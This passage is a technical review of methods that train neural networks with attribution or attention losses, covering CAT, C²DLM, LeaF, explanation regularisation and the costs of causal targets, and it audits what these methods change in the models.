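### Tokens that soak up attention

CAT treats attention as a measure of importance, as do methods that shrink a model's memory by discarding tokens that receive little attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that these memory-shrinking methods assume attention tracks causal importance. It also cites earlier evidence that GPT models store facts mainly in the layers between the attention layers, which an attention map does not show.

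Attention sinks are a clear case where the assumption fails. The attention weights apply to the tokens' *value vectors*, which hold the information that each token passes on. A full stop may receive most of the attention and still contribute almost nothing, because its value vector is very short. In Han, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *C2DLM*, largely the same group as CAT's therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before applying the loss. A row with three tokens and invented numbers shows how much this can change:

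| Token | Attention | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Cause | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Another word | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

By attention alone, the cause gets 0.35 times the average of the other two. By the products, it gets 3.3 times their average. C²DLM sets α to 3 or 5, so at α = 3 this row already meets the requirement, whereas the raw map would suggest that it needed a drastic correction. (The published formula multiplies by the value vector of the token that *pays* attention. That would scale the whole row by one number and leave the ratio as it was, so it is presumably a slip.)

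The correction is only partial. It accounts for the length of the value vectors but not their direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite ways cancel in the sum. Also, after the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from the positions it attended to. In Han and colleagues' cancer example, yellow fingers come before smoking, so a later layer that attends only to "smoking" can still pick up the value for yellow fingers. This resembles the loophole in the attentive mixture of experts, where features could affect the output through the gates.

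### C²DLM and diffusion language models

C²DLM is designed for diffusion language models, which start from an answer of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in any order. Every token can attend to every other, including later ones, so during training the model must often predict a premise from its conclusion. Han and colleagues consider this a waste of effort and use causal labels to prevent it. A teacher model, GLM-4.5, extracts the important statements from a worked solution and links each one to the statements it follows from. Like CAT, the loss encourages attention from an effect to its causes, but it also penalises the squared, weighted attention from a cause to its effects. It treats text outside the extracted statements as neutral.

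All the tests of the method used LoRA on one model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. These are accuracies in percent:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | C²DLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of calculations | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, 200 training puzzles | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, 5,000 training puzzles | 92.1 | 93.0 |
| Cancer risk, 800 examples, same distribution | 85.75 | 93.0 |
| Cancer risk, 800 examples, shifted | 83.0 | 95.0 |
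| Six reasoning benchmarks, average | 61.0 | 62.3 |

The rules of Sudoku determine which cells constrain which, so the labels are certainly correct. The labels helped a lot with 200 puzzles but hardly at all with 5,000. Similarly, the Jacobian penalties were most useful on short records.

The 12-point gain on the chain of calculations is less impressive than it looks. The task is to compute a made-up quantity called Stardust from two inputs through thirteen formulas. LLaDA scored 57.6% when Han and colleagues trained it to give only the final answer, so writing out the steps lowered its accuracy, and the causal labels recovered part of the loss. Some of the gain may also come from faster training rather than higher final accuracy. Han and colleagues report that C²DLM trained 3.2 times faster on this task. They also say that diffusion models need nearly 80 passes through the data to converge,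 but list only 10 for this experiment.

For the six benchmarks, both versions of LLaDA trained on the same 686 labelled problems. The largest gain was 3.6 points on SAT questions, or 8 questions out of 220. The other five gains averaged 0.85 points.

The ablation supports using the value vectors to correct for attention sinks. On three of these benchmarks, C²DLM averaged 65.9% with the value vectors and 61.3% without them. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 64.0%, and LLaDA averaged 62.8% before any fine-tuning, so training with a loss on the raw attention map was worse than not fine-tuning. These averages are noisy, though, since changing α from 3 to 4 removed nearly all of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and changing it to 5 restored most of it.

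### Penalising whatever stands out

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a 2019 text encoder, to classify texts as positive or negative. It has no labels for which tokens are causal or spurious. Each token's score aᵢ is gradient times input, computed by multiplying the token's last-layer vector elementwise by the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to that vector, then summing the products. The method flags the quarter of the tokens with the largest absolute scores, and the attribution loss is the average of aᵢ² over the flagged tokens. If a text has eight tokens and the two largest scores are 0.6 and −0.4, the loss is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26.

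Harkare and colleagues call the flagged tokens potentially spurious, but the rule would also flag "terrible" in a review of a terrible film. In effect, the method penalises heavy dependence on a few tokens, whether or not they are spurious. The penalty can also fall while the relative importance of the tokens stays the same, because the gradient of the prediction loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident of the right answer. Raising that answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the gradient to a tenth and the squared scores to a hundredth.

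They trained on three of four domains (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested on the fourth, with eight random seeds. Their measure is the gap between the F1 scores on the training domains and on the new one. An optional second loss replaces the flagged tokens with plausible alternatives and keeps the classifier's internal representation from changing. The only hard case was tweets:

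| Version | Gap on tweets |
|---|---|
| Both losses | 0.244 ± 0.015 |
| Attribution loss alone | 0.244 ± 0.023 |
| Second loss alone, random tokens | 0.260 ± 0.028 |
| Both losses, random tokens | 0.261 ± 0.020 |

The attribution loss works as well alone as with the second loss, and choosing tokens at random works worse, so choosing them by attribution seems to account for the improvement. This is likely but far from certain, because the differences are between one and two standard errors. The versions hardly differ on the other three domains. On tweets, four established methods for handling new domains had gaps between 0.238 and 0.264.

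The comparison lacks a plain classifier trained on the same three domains. Harkare and colleagues trained their plain RoBERTa on one domain at a time, and the one trained only on Amazon reviews reached an F1 of 0.710 on tweets. Their method, trained on three domains with both losses, reached 0.706. The gap is also an odd measure because it is an absolute difference. When Amazon reviews were the new domain, the classifier did better there than on its training domains, and this counted against it.

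Before designing the loss, they tried to predict which transfers would fail by comparing a model's attributions between domains. They tested three versions of this comparison over 12 pairs of domains, and none had a correlation above 0.21 with the gap. They treat this as a reason to intervene during training instead, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that these attributions identify the tokens that cause the failures.

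### Removing the tokens instead

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, have a similar aim but don't use an attribution loss. Their method, LeaF, uses distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large teacher. They start from problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. For every token in the problem, they compute the size of the loss gradient in both models, rescale each model's values to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the student's from the teacher's. The difference is strongly negative for a token to which the student is sensitive and the teacher is not.

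Guo and colleagues also rescale these differences to run from 0 to 1, and treat tokens below a threshold of around 0.1 as suspect. The lowest rescaled difference is always 0, so the threshold alone would select at least one token in every problem, however similar the two models were. They therefore also require both models to answer correctly once the suspect tokens are removed. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on the original problem and on copies that each lack one suspect passage.

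The method uses gradients only to choose what to delete, so training needs no double backpropagation. The loss compares only outputs, so the student cannot lower it by changing its attributions while keeping its answers the same.

Compared with ordinary distillation, LeaF raised three student models' average scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points across three mathematics benchmarks and by 2.1 to 2.6 points across three coding benchmarks. These gains are for the version that also removes passages from the model's own earlier reasoning. The smallest student, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 13.7% to 12.5% on one coding test. Removing the same number of random tokens, a control that CAT and C²DLM lack, lowered accuracy on two of the mathematics benchmarks and raised it slightly on the third, so the choice of tokens matters.

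In a preliminary test, Guo and colleagues found that deleting the suspect tokens, without any training, raised the students' accuracy by over 20% on mathematics problems. This result deserves less weight because they measured it on problems that the students had already failed, so no change to the text could have lowered accuracy.

### What makes a token causal?

In the Spurious Token Game, "causal" has its usual meaning. The risk equation includes smoking but not yellow fingers, which anyone can confirm by changing one value and recomputing the answer. Even here, the labels are right only because the designers know the equation. An annotator relying on medical knowledge would probably mark hormones and the gene as causes of cancer, which would be wrong in this simulated world.

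CAT's labels are less clearly causal for word problems. In the handwritten example in its prompt, a cave is 762 feet deep and explorers have reached 659 feet, leaving 103. Changing 659 to 600 would change the correct answer to 162, so the number does determine the answer. But the example also lists the word "and" among the causes of 103. Elsewhere, the prompts link "2 bottle caps" to "William", and the text of a multiple-choice option to the letter in front of it. Replacing William with Mary would not change the number of bottle caps. These links record which words belong together, which fits the prompt's instruction to list the earlier tokens that important tokens "should focus on". The paper calls the resulting labels causal knowledge, but they are suggestions about where to direct attention, which may well be useful.

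For C²DLM, two people with degrees in science or engineering checked the links in a sample of 50 solutions. The teacher had failed to produce a usable graph for two of them, and the checkers gave the links in the other 48 an average score of 93%. Without a ground truth, they could judge only whether the listed causes logically accounted for the effect. This shows that the links are plausible, but a mathematics problem can usually be solved in more than one way, and the links describe the solution in the text. *Towards Efficient Reasoning* (Jin, Han and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the usual meaning of "causal". It defines "causal shortcuts" as chains of tokens that guide a model towards correct reasoning, and trains diffusion models on those tokens first, using masking instead of an attention loss. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

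Guo and colleagues call their distracting tokens confounders, and their causal diagram shows these tokens influencing both the rest of the problem and the answer. Their procedure shows only that this student model answers this problem correctly when the tokens are removed, but that is experimental evidence about what the student relies on. CAT's labels are another model's judgments about the text, and nobody tested them against the correct answers or the trained model's behaviour. The passages that people highlight as their reasons are also untested in this way when researchers use them to train text classifiers.

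Errors in such labels may not be random, because the labelling model learned from text that contains many of the same spurious correlations as the student's training data. It may therefore mark a stereotype as a cause. Han and colleagues warn in the CAT paper that even well-meaning experts could lead the assistant to introduce biases that were absent from the training data, and that malicious experts could do so deliberately. Labels for arithmetic problems would be easy to check by changing each number marked as a cause, recomputing the answer, and discarding the link if the answer stays the same. Nobody can recompute the answer to a question about what gives people a fever, so those labels are only as good as the labeller's medical knowledge.

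## Tests of whether a matched attribution changes what the model uses

Training can lower an attribution loss by changing the attribution scores without changing how much the network relies on each input. High agreement between attributions and their target, like that of the attentive mixture of experts, therefore doesn't establish which inputs the network uses. The main evidence for Causal Attention Tuning is better accuracy under a distribution shift, which is more informative but still indirect, since accuracy can rise for other reasons. A direct test needs a second measure of reliance that wasn't used in training.

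### Sentiment classifiers and highlighted words

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) ran such a test in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They fine-tuned a text encoder, BigBird-RoBERTa, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The target attribution marked the words that carry the sentiment. They identified these words from annotators' ratings of individual phrases. The attribution loss was the mean absolute difference between target and attribution, and they trained every version with 15 random seeds.

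One version applied the loss to the attention weights of the last layer. Another applied it to *attention rollout*, which combines the weights of all layers to trace how much of each word reaches the output. A third applied it to gradient times input. Ferreira and colleagues scored each classifier with all of these attributions and with two more, ALTI and DecompX, which follow each word's contribution through the whole network but are too slow to use in training.

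The table gives the chance, in percent, that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. "Forced low" means training had to bring the attribution loss close to the lowest value it could reach, regardless of the effect on the predictions.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
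| Loss on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| The same, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Loss on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| The same, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

The loss on last-layer attention more than doubled the score of that attention, while ALTI rose by 5.5 points and the other three measures did not change. The score for attention in the next-to-last layer rose from 37 to 45, and the scores for the lower layers that Ferreira and colleagues plot changed by at most one point. A classifier can attend to one word in the last layer and still use information that the lower layers copied into that word's position from other words, as with smoking and yellow fingers in the cancer-risk example.

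Rollout covers all the layers, which leaves less room for a model to match the attribution without changing what it uses. With the usual training, adding a loss on rollout hardly changed any measure, including rollout itself, because Ferreira and colleagues chose the settings by classification performance and the attribution loss stayed at twice its minimum. When they forced that loss low, every measure changed, including those not used in training, so these classifiers probably did rely more on the marked words.

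### Did reliance cause the gains elsewhere?

Earlier work had credited such losses with better results on texts from other sources, on the theory that a classifier relying on sensible words carries over better. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on four other sets of reviews. These are average F1 scores:

| Training | Same source | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
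| Loss on last-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Loss on rollout, forced low | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

The classifiers that showed little sign of changed reliance did better on all four, and those that relied more on the marked words did worse. Across individual classifiers, neither agreement with the marked words nor the F1 score on the original source predicted the score elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to cause the gains. They observe that the loss mostly keeps the occasional seed from generalising badly, which raises the average.

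The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The gains are small relative to the spread between seeds, and only the Yelp gain exceeds two standard errors, but any real gain came with little change in reliance. The losses in the last row are harder to interpret. Those classifiers also lost 3.3 points on their training source and between 1.5 and 2.5 points elsewhere, so they seem to be worse in general rather than especially fragile. A milder constraint or better-chosen words might still help.

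Another weakness of the audit is that ALTI and DecompX are themselves attributions. When the loss on last-layer attention was forced low, ALTI rose by 9 points over ordinary training and DecompX fell by 1, so they can't both be measuring the same thing. Deleting the unmarked words and checking whether the prediction changed would have been a useful third test. The results also come from only one encoder trained on one dataset.

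### Random cues, other tasks, and images

Research on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures, may explain why performance can improve without a change in what the network relies on. In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, Quintin describes a study in which random markings of image regions helped about as much as people's markings of the relevant regions. The researchers' explanation was that the extra loss keeps the network from overfitting to patterns in the language of the questions. Quintin guesses that the extra loss keeps gradients small and so makes the network smoother.

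A later paper on VisFIS, a method that combines several losses, found that human markings can work better than random ones. The method's predictions were more accurate when the attributions both agreed with people and described the network faithfully, but agreement without faithfulness did not help.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested a loss on last-layer attention in four small language models on 14 text tasks. Depending on the model, the loss improved the average score on six to eight tasks, about as many as would be expected by chance. The most striking gain was in recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14% for BERT, the oldest of the four models, but did not improve for the other three. On familiar topics, BERT's F1 rose by only 1%. Kamp and colleagues measured performance but did not check whether the loss changed what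 the models relied on. It may not have, because in the previous experiment attention in the same layer changed without a change in reliance.

In the closest thing to a replication, Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a shortcut to the label, which was a coloured square, a matching type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then compared attribution losses with a simpler use of the same masks, training the network partly on images showing only the garment.

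The attribution losses used plain gradients. They improved the agreement with the masks for plain gradients and for two closely related measures, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients. Agreement improved less, and less consistently, for three methods that change the input and measure the effect on the output. The text classifiers showed the same pattern, with measures changing less the more they differed from the one in the loss.

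Dembinsky and colleagues tested this more directly by subtracting the networks' accuracy when shown only the shortcut from their accuracy when shown only the garment. Training on garment-only images increased this difference most reliably, at least for squares and backgrounds, and raised accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 points on average. The attribution losses sometimes increased the difference too, but by less. None of the methods did well with the tint, since cutting out the garment leaves the tint on it.

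### Equal forecasts, different influences

Forecast error is no better as a check on attributions. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (Wang and Liu, 2026) studies marketing mix models, which companies use both to forecast sales and to decide which advertising deserves credit for them. The paper's proposition is that two models have the same forecast error if they agree on all data that can occur. Changing one input by hand can produce data that never occurs, and on that data their outputs can differ.

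Suppose a company always spends twice as much on television, t, as on online advertising, o. Three models of its sales are

f₁ = 3t,  f₂ = 6o,  f₃ = 3t + (t − 2o)².

In a week with t = 2 and o = 1, all three forecast 6, and they also agree in all the other weeks. If the company stops advertising online and keeps its television advertising the same, f₁ still forecasts 6, f₂ forecasts 0 and f₃ forecasts 10.

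As with the copied feature in the linear model trained by hand, an attribution loss whose target gives online advertising no weight would select f₁ over f₂ without increasing forecast error. But it can't distinguish f₁ from f₃. In every week that can occur, t − 2o is zero, so f₃ has the same gradients as f₁, 3 for television and 0 for online. Its attributions and forecasts are therefore both perfect, yet its output still changes when online advertising is removed.

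Wang and Liu's experiments study a related failure they call *attribution bypass*. Their system first learns a graph of which series influence which, then trains a forecaster that receives the graph and can pass information between series only along its arrows. To test which influences the forecaster actually uses, they replace the history of one series with zeros, its average or another company's data, and measure how much each forecast changes. They compare the resulting ranking with the true graph, which is known because the data are synthetic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

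| Graph given to the forecaster | Squared error, 7 steps | Agreement of influences with the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| No arrows | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| All possible arrows | 0.004 | −0.047 |
| Arrows that recur across training runs | 0.004 | 0.091 |

The errors alone would not distinguish these forecasters. In another setting, Wang and Liu changed only the graph in a trained forecaster. The learned graph contained all 110 possible arrows, and agreement was −0.044. Replacing it with the true graph raised agreement to 0.894, while the error rose from 0.336 to 0.360, a small change compared with its spread of 0.24 between seeds. They take this as proof that the forecaster responds to its graph, and that the remaining problem is learning a good one.

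However, the high scores largely result from the forecaster's design. A forecaster that can send information only along the true arrows will show influences mostly along them, almost regardless of what it has learned. Likewise, the forecaster without arrows allows no influences between series, so its score had to be near zero. Its row does show that each series' own past was enough to forecast it well in this benchmark. Because the forecaster didn't need the advertising data, forecast error could reveal little about advertising. The same may well be true of real sales figures, which have seasonal and habitual patterns. Wang and Liu stress that their measure describes the forecaster and does not estimate what advertising causes.

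### Gradients against removal

A small gradient doesn't guarantee that removal will have a small effect. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared the two in small transformers that learned to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each network had 16 attention heads and 4 ordinary layers. Ye ranked these 20 parts by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when a part's output was replaced by its mean. The test lists were longer than any in training.

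The rank correlation between gradients and removal was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. For sorting, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across random seeds. Compared with removal, gradients ranked heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low.

Ye interprets this as a failure of gradients, but some of it seems to result from removing only one part at a time. On the sorting task, removing a single overrated part lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a network's overrated parts together lowered it by 43.8 points. The parts are evidently redundant, much like the duplicate features that receive no importance from a Granger target. The gradient therefore overstated how much the network needs any one of these parts, but correctly indicated that it uses them as a group.

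These gradients are with respect to weights, not inputs, so the figures don't apply directly to attribution losses. They are still a reason not to treat a gradient as a substitute for removal, or a single removal as a conclusive test of reliance.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain anything since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that attention in text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these alternative weights had been constructed separately for each text, which does not show that a network could learn them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being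 the only possible one.

The defenders' reply is much weaker for attribution losses, because training does find the alternative weights, in one network that works for all texts. The sentiment classifiers trained with the loss on last-layer attention have very different attention from the ordinary ones but the same F1 score on the original source. The weights do take part in the computation, as the defenders say, but they show which positions a layer reads, not which words the classifier uses.

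Some researchers have a separate goal of making attention maps that people find convincing. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) got closer to it in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, using methods that included training attention on human annotations.

### Auditing with a measure that was not in the loss

There is a general objection to all training on interpretability measures, which Dembinsky and colleagues phrase in terms of Goodhart's law: once training optimises a measure directly, the measure can improve without the thing it stood for. Before training, a heat map on the garment was some evidence that the network used the garment. After training on heat maps, it is much weaker evidence. (People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which is another reason not to take a good-looking one at face value.)

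The usual reply is to train on one measure and audit with another. This works only if the two measures differ enough, as the image experiments with the gradient family show, and if researchers don't use the audit to choose settings. If a researcher tries ten penalty weights and keeps the one with the best audit result, the audit becomes a weak training target too.

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to training a network to match gradient-based maps of an image and its flipped or rotated copy, because the maps can agree while the network uses different evidence. Their method instead finds a small set of image regions that is enough for the network to recognise the object, then trains the network so that the corresponding regions are also enough in the copy. The loss depends on the network's outputs for partial images, so changing the heat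 map alone can't lower it.

After this training, the overlap between the regions found before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for two methods that match gradient-based maps. In the method's own attributions, the highest-scoring point fell on the object in 89.1% of images, up from 82.4%, but in a gradient-based attribution the figure barely changed, from 86.6% to 86.4%. Accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual poses and settings rose from 36.1% to 40.9%. One of the gradient-based methods reached 39.1%, so most of that gain did not depend on the better measure.

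### Clamping one input at a time

For forecasters, Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, offer an audit that needs no gradients or attention weights. They freeze a trained forecaster, run it once on the real data, and run it again with one value of series i clamped to an extreme, usually the highest value in its record. The influence of i on series j at delay t is the difference between the two forecasts,

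Sᵢⱼ(t) = |x̂ⱼ(t) with i clamped − x̂ⱼ(t)|.

If series i is rainfall and j is a river's level, and clamping the rainfall changes the river forecasts for the next four hours by 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the influence has a strength of 0.8 and a delay of three hours. To decide how many links to keep, the method hides all inputs except the supposed causes and measures how much worse the same forecaster performs, with a penalty for each extra link.

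Redden and colleagues applied this to CausalFormer, a time-series transformer with a built-in method for identifying causes. Over 50 datasets with known delays, the share of links assigned the correct delay rose by a median of 0.30. On the Lorenz-96 system, it rose from 0.40 to 0.99. The forecaster did not change, so it had already learned the correct delays and the built-in method failed to recover them. Identification of the links themselves improved too little to rule out chance.

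Redden and colleagues say that the result describes the forecaster, not the world, which is what an audit of reliance should do. They did not use their method on networks trained with an attribution loss, but it could be applied to them. It would catch f₃ from the advertising example, because clamping o breaks the fixed ratio. However, clamping one series at a time may miss inputs that can substitute for each other, and the method can't show feedback between two series because it keeps only the stronger direction for each pair.

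### Making removal a fair test

A harder problem is that clamped or deleted inputs may be unlike anything the network has seen. If a sentiment classifier's prediction changes when "not" is replaced with a blank, the cause may be the missing word or the blank itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its definition of a faithful attribution. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how removing an input changes the output, and the network must have trained on the kind of inputs that the removal produces.

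Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition through its ordinary training. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has been replaced by a mask. A text with one masked token is nothing unusual for it. The importance of token i is then the drop in the output's score when the mask takes its place,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i).

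Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with doing the same in fine-tuning, which would suit existing classifiers. With such a classifier, an attribution loss is easy to audit. If the attributions imply that masking a word should lower the score by 0.1, but the score falls by 0.9, the attributions are wrong about that word, however well they match their target.

Training on masked inputs changes the network being audited. The network learns to use whatever input remains, so if a text names a city twice, masking either mention may barely change the output. This is the distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between ignoring an influence and cutting it. Masking both mentions would help if the auditor knows that they refer to the same city.

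The same condition reveals an imbalance in the experiments with pasted clothes. The test on garment-only images favoured the networks trained on such images, because the networks with attribution losses had not seen any before the test. The networks trained on garment-only images were also more accurate on complete images with random shortcuts, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

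## What the methods cost in accuracy, and why

An attribution loss gives training a second goal, which could plausibly make predictions worse. The table shows one result for each of the main cases, given as accuracy unless marked otherwise.

| Method and data | Source of the target | Attribution | Without the loss | With it | Test data shifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive mixture, prescriptions (error) | Granger target | Attention | 33.08% | 33.85% | No |
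| Attentive mixture, cancer genes (error) | Granger target | Attention | 4.86% | 2.16% | No |
| CREDO, Boston housing | Expert's prior | Input gradient | 88.2% | 85.3% | No |
| Adaptive-CaRe, ALARM (F1) | Estimated graph | Gradient times input | 0.70 | 0.56 | No |
| CAT, cancer-risk game | Labels from a language model | Attention | 93.25% | 93.5% | No |
| CAT, cancer-risk game | Labels from a language model | Attention | 64.5% | 90.5% | Yes |
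| Adaptive-CaRe, synthetic patients (F1) | Estimated graph | Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes |
| RioT, metal press | Expert's marks | Integrated gradients | 66% | 82% | Yes |
| Counterfactual images, lung nodules | Radiologists' marks | Smallest change to the image | 53.5% | 70.1% | Yes |
| Sentiment classifier, films from another source (F1) | Annotators' ratings | Attention rollout | 91.0 | 89.6 | Yes |

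Without a shift, performance fell in three of the five rows. With a shift, it rose by 16 to 26 points in three rows, stayed level in one and fell in one. In the three rows with large gains, a particular feature no longer predicted the label in the test data, and the target steered the network away from that feature. Those gains show how much the loss helps when its target excludes the right feature. The other two shifted rows don't meet that condition. Adaptive-CaRe's mask discarded a reliable symptom along with the spurious feature, and there was little reason to expect the unmarked words in film reviews to mislead a classifier on other data.

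On the sleep recordings with a wave planted in one stretch, Kraus and colleagues report that RioT lowered a network's accuracy on the training data from 100% to 60% but raised it on the clean test data from 10% to 54%. A network trained without the wave reached 68% on its own training data, so most of the 40 lost points had come from the wave.

### One curve rises as the other falls

A small linear model reproduces this pattern. Let X be a cause of a disease, Y the severity of the disease, and Z a blood test that responds to it:

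Y = X + e₁,  Z = Y + e₂,

where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent and each has variance 1. The model predicts Y as aX + bZ. For any given b the best a is 1 − b, which leaves

Y − (1 − b)X − bZ = (1 − b)e₁ − be₂,

so the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b². The best predictor is 0.5X + 0.5Z, with an error of 0.5. A model that uses only the cause predicts X and has an error of 1. The blood test halves the error even though it causes nothing.

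A causal-graph target gives Z no weight. The model's gradient with respect to Z is b, so a squared attribution loss is b², and training minimises

(1 − b)² + b² + λb².

The solution is b = 1/(2 + λ). If the laboratory then mixes up its samples, so that Z still has variance 3 but is unrelated to the patient, the error becomes 1 + 4b². Of this, e₁ contributes 1, the missing part of X contributes b², and the meaningless readings contribute 3b².

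| Penalty weight λ | Weight b of the blood test | Error without a shift | Error with Z unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Early increases in λ add far less ordinary error than later ones for each unit of shifted error they remove. Raising λ from 0 to 2 adds 0.125 to the ordinary error and reduces the shifted error by 0.75, while raising it from 8 to infinity adds 0.18 and reduces the shifted error by only 0.04. Ordinary training ends at the minimum of its error curve, where the curve is flat, so a small move away adds almost no error.

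This assumes that the target excludes the right feature. If an expert mistakenly ruled out X, the model would predict ⅔Z, with an error of 0.67 without the shift and 3.33 with it. Both errors are larger than they would be with no attribution loss.

### What a Granger target ought to cost

A Granger target lets the model use the blood test, Z. Leaving out Z raises the error from 0.5 to 1, and leaving out X raises it to 0.67, so Z gets three quarters of the target and X one quarter. A feature gets a target of zero only if the predictions are just as good without it, so in principle zeroing it doesn't reduce accuracy. A causal-graph target, by contrast, can require a model to give up its best predictor. However, because a Granger target lets the model rely on the blood test, it offers no protection when the laboratory mixes up its samples.

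The attentive mixture nevertheless forecast prescriptions slightly worse with the Granger loss than without it, possibly because its attention has to match exact shares. The best predictor weights X and Z equally, and a linear model that had to weight them one to three could not get its error below 0.56. A mixture of experts can partly compensate by rescaling its experts' predictions. If the experts predict 2X and ⅔Z, attention weights of ¼ and ¾ give 0.5X + 0.5Z. But the real target shares differ from example to example, and each expert receives only its own feature, so it can't correct for changes in attention that depend on the other features.

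Schwab and colleagues suspect that conflicting gradients cause the loss of accuracy. In the blood-test model with λ = 2, training stops at b = ¼ because the prediction loss pushes b up exactly as strongly as the attribution loss pushes it down. More training cannot resolve this conflict, since the two losses favor different values of b. When a useless feature has a Granger target of zero, both losses favor the same final solution, so they can conflict only before training reaches it. A better training schedule might then recover the lost accuracy, though nobody seems to have tried this on the prescription data.

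The architecture itself also reduces accuracy. Even before the Granger loss was added, the mixture's error on the prescription data was 0.29 points higher than that of a recurrent network, which had the lowest error at 32.79%. CREDO restricts the function differently, by favouring the same slope for every house.

Bad estimates of the target can also reduce accuracy, as when duplicate features make each other look unimportant. A small share of random errors seems to do little harm. When Kraus and colleagues replaced up to 10% of the correctly marked time steps or frequencies with random ones, performance declined only slightly. But the errors of an estimated graph or a labelling model are less likely to be random.

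The loss also helped in some cases without any distribution shift. In the cancer-risk game, for example, Han and colleagues found an average gain of 3.95 points on test data from the training distribution. A target can add information about which features to ignore, which is useful when data are scarce. Suppose the blood-test model also receives 100 features of pure noise and has 200 patients to learn from. With normally distributed data, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 1.03 on new patients, because it fits the noise. A target that correctly zeroes the 100 useless features reduces this to 0.51. A causal-graph target that also removes the blood test gives 1.01, so it does not increase the error here. With unlimited data, removing the blood test would double the error.

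### Causal features on sixteen natural shifts

The argument for accepting a loss of accuracy is that causal relationships should hold where correlations break. The CREDO paper, *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, includes a small test of this with two known functions. The networks were trained on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested on inputs between 1 and 2. For log(1 + 2x), CREDO reduced the mean squared error from 0.094 to 0.073. Repeating the function's value at x = 1 would give 0.098, so the improvement is modest but real. For sin(x) + eʸ, with only y outside its training range, the error fell from 21.75 to 20.29. Keeping eʸ at its value for y = 1 would give 5.6, so if the errors are on the function's own scale, both networks extrapolated very badly.

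Natural shifts are a harder and more relevant test. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks on real tabular data, with outcomes such as income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset was divided into domains, for instance by race in the diabetes data, so that a model could be trained on some domains and tested on another.

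They sorted the features using published research and, for hospital data, advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, only four of 25 features qualified: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features added obesity, diet and others that diabetes can also influence. High blood pressure was classed as "anti-causal" because diabetes raises the risk of it.

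Nastl and Hardt then trained 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks, and methods designed to find invariant relationships. They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones, within the error bars. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in the new domains than the causal models' accuracy did. Part of the reason is that the causal features often predicted very little. In seven tasks, the models that used them mostly guessed the most common answer.

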